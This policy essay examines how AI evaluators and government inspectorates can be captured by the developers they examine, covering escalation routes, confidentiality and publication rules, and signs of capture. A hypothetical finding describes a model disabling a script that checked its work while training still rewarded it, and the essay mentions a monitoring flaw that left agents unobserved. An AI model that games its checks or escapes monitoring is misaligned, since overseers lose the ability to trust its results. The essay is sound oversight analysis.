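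In Britain, civil servants who believe they have been asked to breach the Civil Service Code, which requires honesty and impartiality, can complain within their department and then to the independent Civil Service Commission. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 also protects workers who report certain dangers and offences. Neither was designed for disagreements about how to interpret a model's behaviour.

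A legislature can give a suppressed finding more force than any of these offices can, because it can hold hearings and cut budgets. In August 2026 Congress began asking why CAISSI had gone quiet, which at least made the question public. But legislators cannot ask for a finding they don't know exists. In Britain, civil servants also speak for their ministers when they appear before parliamentary committees, so an inspector could not easily use a hearing to contradict their minister.

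### Escalation by embedded evaluators

Private evaluators instead report through the company they are examining. Charnock and colleagues describe four ways to handle a serious finding. The evaluators can tell only the developer, or the agreement can let them escalate to a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent body such as the board, or a government.

METR's account of its work at Anthropic in March mentions no formal escalation process. One of the flaws METR found had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours after the discovery. That bug was simple to fix, and a sensible company would want to hear about it. If METR had found a problem that would delay Anthropic by three months, and Anthropic had refused to act, METR would have had no agreed next step.

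Sending findings to a named employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, makes them less likely to get lost in the team that caused the problem, and it places little burden on the company. But the officer is still an employee, and may lack the authority to stop a training run that the chief executive wants.

At OpenAI, Transluce can take disputes as far as the Safety and Security Committee, and can approach the committee directly if the usual route through the company's staff fails. The committee will also get the complete, unredacted findings. This matters most for models that OpenAI uses only internally, because the agreement forbids Transluce to publish results about them.

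These terms are better than those METR's account describes at Anthropic, but they don't require the committee to do anything with what it reads. Transluce's published terms set no deadline for a reply. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a model's release over safety concerns, so it has more authority than a safety officer. Requiring it to answer serious findings within a fixed period, such as ten working days, would put very little burden on OpenAI.

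Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking unresolved concerns to the Trust. The trustees could eventually replace directors who ignored a danger, but that would do little about a model that was already running. The Trust's independence also depends on who serves on it, and one trustee, Tino Cuéllar, has since joined the company.

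Reporting to a government puts the decision beyond the company's control. Charnock and colleagues imagine a largely unredacted report to officials in exceptional cases, such as a possible crime or an imminent danger, under thresholds that the two sides have agreed in advance. They accept that developers may refuse to host evaluators on these terms while access is voluntary. The evaluator also needs a government body that can act. The EU AI Office has the necessary powers, but CAISSI does not, and a report sent to it would enter the same uncertain chain of command as the centre's own findings.

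An evaluator who reports without the developer's agreement takes a considerable personal risk. US law protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to the government to report a suspected breach of the law. But a lab can run a dangerous model without breaking any law, and an evaluator who reports it might face a lawsuit for breach of contract. Charnock and colleagues want agreements to protect evaluators from retaliation by their own organisation as well as by the developer. An evaluation group that fears losing its access has a reason to silence an employee who goes to the authorities.

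### Designing an AI inspectorate

The easiest reform would be to preserve the inspector's original finding. The inspector would sign and date it before anyone else edited it, the agency would store that version, and anyone who changed the conclusion would have to record a reason. Serious findings would go to the agency head in their original form, with the team leader's comments attached. Managers could still correct mistakes, but they could no longer soften a finding without leaving a record. Inspectors may respond by writing more defensively, and the agency would have to protect another set of documents containing developers' secrets.

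An oversight body could also separate managing the relationship with the developer from approving findings. The manager who has to arrange future access would then have no power over inspectors' reports. A large agency would need one more post per team. In an institute with a dozen inspectors, the approving official may know little about the company and have to ask the relationship manager for advice anyway.

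A dissent procedure for AI could borrow the NRC's panel and its new deadlines, but someone who did not approve the disputed finding should make the decision. If three people spend ten working days on each case, a dissent takes 30 working days, or about six weeks of one person's time. The bigger difficulty is that a small institute would rarely use the procedure. The NRC has more than 2,500 employees and sees at most about ten formal dissents a year. At that rate, an institute with 50 staff would see one roughly every five years, so staff would forget how the procedure worked and would all know who had used it. Several small agencies could share a single ombudsman and a pool of panel members with security clearance, though developers would have to accept that a few more outsiders might see their material.

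Where to put the inspectorate is a harder choice. If it sits under the president or prime minister, it can get quick action against a powerful company, but the leader can also silence it with one phone call. A ministry provides money and staff, but the inspectorate must then compete with the ministry's other aims. An independent commission with several members, fixed terms and its own levy is the hardest to pressure. However, it needs legislation, takes years to set up, and could end up slow and isolated.

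A government could get the president's or prime minister's attention without giving them control by letting them see findings but not change them. The inspectorate would send urgent findings to the head of government and to a legislative committee on the same day, under the same confidentiality rules. Ministers could still decide to do nothing, but they would know that the committee had seen the same findings. Committees leak, and some developers would share less with an institute that relied on voluntary access and reported to one, so this arrangement would work best once the law guarantees access.

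## Confidential access and accountability to the public

Developers open their systems to outsiders only if much of what they see, such as training code, stays private, and a law that compelled access would also have to protect what inspectors saw. But this secrecy can also protect a lenient overseer. If an evaluator concludes that a safeguard works and the evidence is confidential, readers can't check whether the conclusion is sound or a favour to the developer. A legislative committee that receives urgent findings in confidence can question a minister about them, but voters, customers and outside experts still can't read them.

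Secrecy also makes the other routes to capture safer for everyone involved. An evaluator who softens a draft to keep access risks little damage to their reputation if no outsider will see the draft.

### What needs to stay secret

| Information | Harm from publishing it | How long the harm lasts | What an overseer could publish instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Anyone could run the model without safeguards | Years | Nothing, since readers don't need them |
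| Training methods | Rivals could copy them | Months to a few years | Whether the method rewarded bad behaviour |
| Unfixed security flaws | Attackers could use them | Until the developer fixes them | How serious the flaw was and how long the fix took |
| Personal data of users and staff | Loss of privacy | Decades | Totals and anonymised examples |
| Dangerous or reusable test material | Misuse, and models that have learned the answers | As long as anyone uses the test | The kind of test and the score |
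| Ignored warnings, failed safeguards, skipped tests | Embarrassment, lost sales, new regulation | – | A full account |

Some of these secrets belong to the evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation has to protect the evaluator's private information as well as the developer's. A developer that sees the test questions could train its model on them, perhaps by accident, and the score would mean very little. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out principles for government and private evaluators. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold details such as weapons-related datasets and techniques for defeating safeguards. Apollo Research has a similar rule that limits sensitive information to as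 few people as is practical. Gaps in a report may therefore come from the evaluator rather than the developer, so readers need to know who asked for each one.

The last row of the table is hard to separate from the others in practice. A sentence such as "The monitoring system misses a third of what agents do" is embarrassing to the developer, and it is also slightly useful to an attacker until the flaw is fixed. A developer that wants the sentence removed will cite security, and will sometimes be right. The overseer can ask what a rival or an attacker could do with the sentence that they couldn't do without it. The figure of one third is almost no help to them, but the name of the setting that switches the monitoring off would help them a great deal, so the overseer can publish the figure and withhold the name.

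### The publication terms at OpenAI

The principles OpenAI published in September gave developers time to fix problems before publication and, as Constantin also reported, let them request redactions. The November agreements kept both protections. OpenAI's protocols for the assessments cover publication and "responsible disclosure periods", a computer security term for the time a company gets to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public.

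Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI receives the report before release and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this wording hardly limits what OpenAI can ask for. Transluce keeps editorial control and may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. But disputes over redactions follow the same route as disputes over access, so nobody outside OpenAI's governance would settle them.

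Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Embedded evaluation is valuable largely because it covers such models, so the public will learn least about the systems that nobody else can test. OpenAI has a reasonable commercial worry, since a detailed report could reveal an unannounced product to rivals. A statement that an unnamed internal model had deceived its testers would reveal much less, but the agreement appears to forbid that too. It is unclear from Transluce's published terms whether the ban ends once OpenAI releases the model.

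Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are better on redaction. Apollo will publish one report on whether training rewarded subversion and another on the other three claims it is examining. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. The word "simply" will matter a lot, because an unfavourable finding will usually rest on confidential evidence, and OpenAI can ask for that evidence to be removed.

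Apollo has also agreed not to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information (in effect, confirms it in writing) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule makes sense because engineers can misremember or exaggerate, and they may talk more freely if a stray remark can't go straight into a public report. But it also lets OpenAI block publication of any testimony Apollo can't establish independently, and employees' testimony is most valuable when it contradicts the company's official account.

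### One finding, from draft to publication

Imagine that Apollo's evaluators read 400 episodes from the training of a released OpenAI model. In 48 of them, or 12%, the model switched off a script that checked its work, and the automatic grader gave it full marks anyway. An engineer tells them the team noticed this in June and carried on because a fix would have delayed training by three weeks. The evaluators put all of this in their draft, along with a page on how the grader works.

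The evaluators need an attestation for the engineer's remark, and OpenAI declines to give one. They look for a document that shows the same thing and find a June message that mentions the problem but not the reason for carrying on. They can now establish that someone knew in June, but the message is confidential, and OpenAI asks them to remove it. OpenAI also asks them to cut the page on the grader, because a rival could copy the design, and to cut the counts, because they would show how the company samples its training data. Apollo accepts all three requests. OpenAI repairs the grader during the disclosure period.

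The public might then read something like this:

> Training sometimes rewarded the model for disabling checks on its work. OpenAI has since changed the grader. We removed supporting evidence at OpenAI's request, which makes it harder for readers to judge how often training rewarded this behavior. At least one employee knew of the problem before training ended. OpenAI declined to attest to a statement about why training continued.

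This disclosure is far better than silence, because a journalist could ask OpenAI about the refused attestation and a legislator could ask for the missing counts. But "sometimes" could mean 12% of episodes or 0.1%, and an evaluator who wanted to please OpenAI could have used the same word for 60%. The refusal is also ambiguous, since OpenAI might have declined to confirm the engineer's explanation because it was wrong.

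If the model had been internal-only and the evaluator had worked under Transluce's terms, the Safety and Security Committee would have received the full finding, and the public would have read nothing about it.

OpenAI could also attest to the remark and request no redactions, and neither Apollo nor Transluce had published a report by 5 December. But METR's October assessment of Anthropic has already lost evidence this way, and its readers know to be cautious mainly because METR told them how much of its best evidence Anthropic had redacted.

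### The law on government overseers

Contracts bind private evaluators to confidentiality, and freedom of information laws don't cover their files. Government inspectors must follow secrecy laws, but the public can request their records under freedom of information laws.

In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The penalty is up to a year in prison and the loss of the job. The Act also covers information about a company's "operations" and "style of work". The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Many courts used to require evidence that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Food Marketing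 Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government promises to do the same. Almost everything a lab shows CAISI would probably qualify. Since 2016, Congress has required agencies to foresee some harm from releasing a record before they withhold it, which gives requesters an argument, though not a strong one.

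Exemption 5 matters more for detecting capture because it lets an agency withhold internal drafts and advice, the records that would show a manager softening an inspector's finding. The Act also covers only records the agency holds, so if an inspector reads a file on the developer's laptop and takes no copy, the public cannot use the Act to obtain that file.

British law is slightly more favorable to requesters. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to the UK institute because it is part of a government department. A department that wants to withhold information because releasing it would harm commercial interests must weigh that harm against the public interest in release. A requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal. However, a separate exemption covers information that someone else supplied in confidence, if releasing it would give them grounds to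 sue. That exemption has no formal balancing test, though judges consider the public interest when they decide whether a lawsuit would succeed. Departments can also refuse requests on national security grounds, which readily apply to tests for cyber and biological risks.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Commission and others who apply the law to protect trade secrets, source code and the effectiveness of inspections. Officials remain bound by professional secrecy after they leave. The public can request documents under Regulation 1049/2001, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or an investigation. The exception is when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, which requesters seldom succeed in showing when a commercial secret is involved.

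California exempts the summaries and incident reports it receives under SB 53 from its public records law. But the statute also requires developers to publish some safety documents themselves. A developer that redacts one must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. This is a good rule, and agreements with embedded evaluators could include it with almost no extra work.

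### What the testing institutes publish

The UK institute publishes a fair amount and has become more specific over time. In early 2024 it said it would release selected results but keep its detailed methods private so that nobody could manipulate the tests. Its first results, that May, covered five models identified only by colours such as Red and Purple, so readers learned that some safeguards were easy to defeat but not which developers' they were. By the end of the year it was publishing the results of joint tests with the American institute and naming the model and developer. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* later pooled results from more than 30 models, and in October 2026 it published the investigation of its own cyber incident.

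A report that pools results across developers shows the public how fast AI is improving without giving any developer a reason to withdraw. This is useful for policy, but readers can't match a result to a company, so the report is of little help in judging whether the institute is lenient.

By contrast, the American centre has stopped publishing research that includes reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, contrasted this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles and shares the data with the public. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

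The silence has several possible explanations. The centre is short of money and has lost staff, so it may have had little ready to publish. Officials may have wanted control over the message, or developers may have asked for confidentiality. OpenAI had by then urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is some evidence against the last explanation. But a company can want a well-funded tester and still prefer to keep the results private. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the centre had never committed to a publication schedule, so nobody can point to a particular report that should have appeared.

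### Public nuclear reports and secret bank examinations

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts most of its inspection reports in an online library. Each report names the plant, describes what the inspectors found and rates the significance of each finding, from green for minor to red for the most serious. Nearby residents can read the reports, as can engineers who scrutinize them for campaign groups. The agency withholds the details of security inspections because they would help an attacker.

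Bank examinations are secret by law. The reports belong to the regulator, and a bank may not publish its own supervisory rating. Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act lets regulators withhold anything related to an examination. Regulators generally publish formal enforcement orders, but most criticism never leads to one.

The main argument for secrecy in bank supervision is the danger of a bank run. Banks lend out most of the money their customers deposit, so even a sound bank can't repay everyone at once. A published report that a bank might fail could therefore prompt enough withdrawals to make it fail. Regulators also argue that bankers speak more candidly when their answers stay private.

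The failure of Silicon Valley Bank illustrates the risks of both secrecy and disclosure in supervision. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, and the bank closed the next morning. The Federal Reserve then released its supervisory records, which showed that the bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers. Examiners had seen many of the problems, but their superiors had been slow to force changes. Depositors and investors had no way to know this at the time. Publishing the findings a year earlier might have put pressure on the bank and its supervisors, or it might have started the run sooner.

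Even in banking, disclosing weaknesses doesn't always cause runs. In 2009 American regulators published stress tests of 19 large banks, naming ten that needed more capital, and the results calmed investors. The government had promised to provide capital if private investors didn't, so the tests show only that publication can be safe when a remedy is ready.

The bank-run argument for confidentiality applies poorly to AI. A bad report on a bank can lead depositors to withdraw their money and cause the failure they feared, but a lab's models don't become more dangerous when customers leave. The closest parallel is an unfixed security flaw, because publishing it could prompt an attack, but that justifies secrecy only until the flaw is fixed.

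A better argument for confidentiality is that it encourages candour, which matters especially while developers can refuse access. Engineers will stop speaking openly if they expect their remarks to appear in the newspaper. Still, workers at nuclear plants talk to inspectors even though the inspectors' reports are public. Aviation is a closer precedent. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential accounts of errors and near misses from pilots and others, removed the identifying details and published many of the accounts in a database. A report on an AI developer could likewise describe what happened without identifying who admitted it.

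Publication doesn't guarantee a tough regulator either. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. The public inspection reports contained no warning because the inspectors had missed the corrosion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also let the owner postpone a shutdown for checks by about six weeks, and its inspector general concluded that it had done so largely to spare the owner money. That is close to what Carpenter and Moss mean by capture, and the commission is one of the more open regulators in the United States.

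The nuclear power industry also has private oversight. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect plants and keeps its evaluations confidential. The institute gave some of its reports to the government on condition that they stay private. When a campaign group sued for them, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that information is exempt from disclosure if its owner supplied it voluntarily and doesn't normally release information of that kind. Under this arrangement, plants get frank criticism from their peers, and the public can still read the government inspectors' findings. AI has acquired something like this private oversight before the public kind.

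### Ways to publish part of the truth

A public report with a closed annex is the obvious compromise. The evaluator publishes its conclusions and sends the evidence to a body that can protect it. Transluce's unredacted copy for the Safety and Security Committee is such an annex, but the committee is part of the organisation being assessed. A government office would be a better recipient. The usual problem with closed annexes is that awkward material ends up in them, where it escapes public criticism. Requiring the public report to list every annex finding in one line, with a rating of its seriousness, would limit this.

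Legislators with security clearance could read the annex. The American intelligence committees and Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee already oversee secret work this way. But a legislator who reads something alarming may be unable to tell anyone. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he wasn't allowed to describe the interpretation. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the mass collection of phone records. Cleared legislators are much less useful when they need public support than when they can act in private, for example by cutting a budget.

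A second body could instead audit the inspectors. Brundage and colleagues modelled their "auditor of auditors" on America's Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which re-examines a selection of audits and publishes the deficiencies it finds without naming the clients. The board publishes criticisms of an audit firm's internal quality controls only if the firm fails to address them within 12 months, which gives the firm a strong reason to fix them. An AI version could rate how well METR or a government institute had done its work without revealing the developer's secrets.

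Such a body can be captured too. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained the board's lists of which KPMG audits it planned to inspect, which were valuable to the firm because they were confidential. The staff had help from people who had moved from the board to KPMG and from one who hoped to. KPMG reported the leak when its leaders learned of it, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty for the leak and for cheating in internal exams.

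When a bank's collapse costs the deposit insurance fund enough money, the banking regulator's inspector general must examine what the supervisors did and publish a report. A law could require the same kind of review and report after any serious AI incident at a developer with inspectors or embedded evaluators, including a review of their notes and drafts. Inspectors who knew that someone might read their files after an accident would have a reason to record their doubts.

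Delayed release suits secrets that go out of date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and publishes the details if it misses that deadline. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can update. The deadline is effective because it doesn't depend on the company's consent. Deadlines for AI could vary with the secret, perhaps 90 days for a flaw in monitoring and two years for a training method. If everything had to wait two years, safety reports would be out of date when published, since the developer would have replaced the model several times by then.

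Fixed publication dates address another problem, which is that a government can approve a report and then put off releasing it. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister in October 2019, but it wasn't published until the following July, after a general election. If CAISI had to publish something about every major model within, say, 60 days of finishing a test, even a single page stating that the rest was classified, a failure to publish would be news. Developers would reasonably want the period to start after the model's release, so that the schedule didn't reveal an unannounced model.

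Evaluators can easily guard a confidential report against later tampering by publishing its hash on the day they finish it. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document, and changing even one letter of the document produces a different string. The hash would not reveal the report's contents, but if a court or legislature obtained the report years later, anyone could check whether it was the original version.

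More ambitious technical methods would reduce the need to trust people. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* explores cryptographic and hardware-based approaches. In a typical hardware scheme, the developer loads its model and the evaluator loads its test into a sealed computing environment, so the developer can't see the questions and the evaluator can't see the weights. The environment runs the test, releases only the score, and signs it to show which model and test produced it. This could work well for a standard test of hacking ability, but it wouldn't help an evaluator who needs to read messages, interview engineers and follow up on suspicions.

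### Disclosing the conditions of the work

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, asks evaluators to publish the conditions they worked under, such as their access and resources, whether or not the findings are published. Readers can then judge how far to trust the conclusions. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped to write the standard, says it meets the access requirement by testing versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It has also published reports on pre-release tests, including its work on GPT-5.5, independently of the developer, so readers can compare its account with the developer's.

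Transluce will document its conditions under AEF-1 in its final report. Developers have little reason to object to this disclosure, because stating that the evaluator had six weeks and couldn't publish on internal models doesn't help a rival. Disclosure also changes how people read a favourable conclusion, since "We found no deception" is stronger evidence from a team that saw every transcript than from one that saw only those OpenAI picked.

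AEF-1's weakness is that evaluators fill in the form themselves and nobody checks their answers. An evaluator can also describe its access accurately and still write a timid report. The form is best at revealing pressure applied through access and money, and it reveals very little about whether an evaluator has come to share the developer's views.

Apollo Research wants embedded evaluations to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and to report the results publicly, which would make an evaluator's timidity somewhat easier to spot. According to Constantin, OpenAI's own definition requires a safety claim to name the risks and conditions it covers, along with its assumptions and limits. If OpenAI published each claim in advance, the evaluator would have to mark it "supported", "refuted" or "could not determine", and those verdicts are much harder to fudge than a paragraph of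 general impressions.

### Signs of capture that outsiders could see

A single favourable report reveals almost nothing. Say a reader starts with a 20% suspicion that an evaluator is captured, and believes that a captured evaluator approves 90% of safeguards while an honest one approves 60%. One approval raises the suspicion only to about 27%. Five approvals in a row, of five different safeguards, raise it to

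(0.2 × 0.9⁵) / (0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.6⁵) ≈ 0.65.

The developer may simply have five good safeguards, so the reader would want to know how other evaluators judged similar ones. Still, the calculation shows why an evaluator's whole record is far more informative than any one report, and why readers lose evidence when results stay internal.

Flaws that surface later are stronger evidence. If an evaluator approves a company's monitoring in April and a failure in it becomes public in June, outsiders can ask whether the flaw was there in April and whether the evaluator could have seen it. One miss may be bad luck, but it would be hard to find an innocent explanation if the evaluator missed several flaws, all in the same company's favour, while catching similar ones elsewhere.

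The pattern of redactions could also show whether they favour the developer. A cleared reader could compare the public and complete versions of a report and publish only the number of redacted passages that were unfavourable to the developer. If redactions were equally likely to fall on favourable and unfavourable passages, 16 or more out of 20 would be unfavourable only about 0.6% of the time. Unfavourable passages describe security flaws more often and may need more protection, so the reader should compare the redacted passages with others that were just as sensitive but stayed in.

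Outsiders can look for some signs of capture without confidential access. They can record how long each report took to appear and check whether critical reports took longer. They can also notice when an evaluator stops listing the requests that the developer refused, when its reports drop the section on limitations, or when a developer replaces an evaluator after a harsh report. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, but a developer or evaluator that has one can usually give it without revealing a secret.

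Some kinds of capture would not show up in a report as redactions, refused requests or delays. If evaluators share the developer's view that something isn't a problem, they may never look for it. Only someone else who examines the same systems would find the problem.
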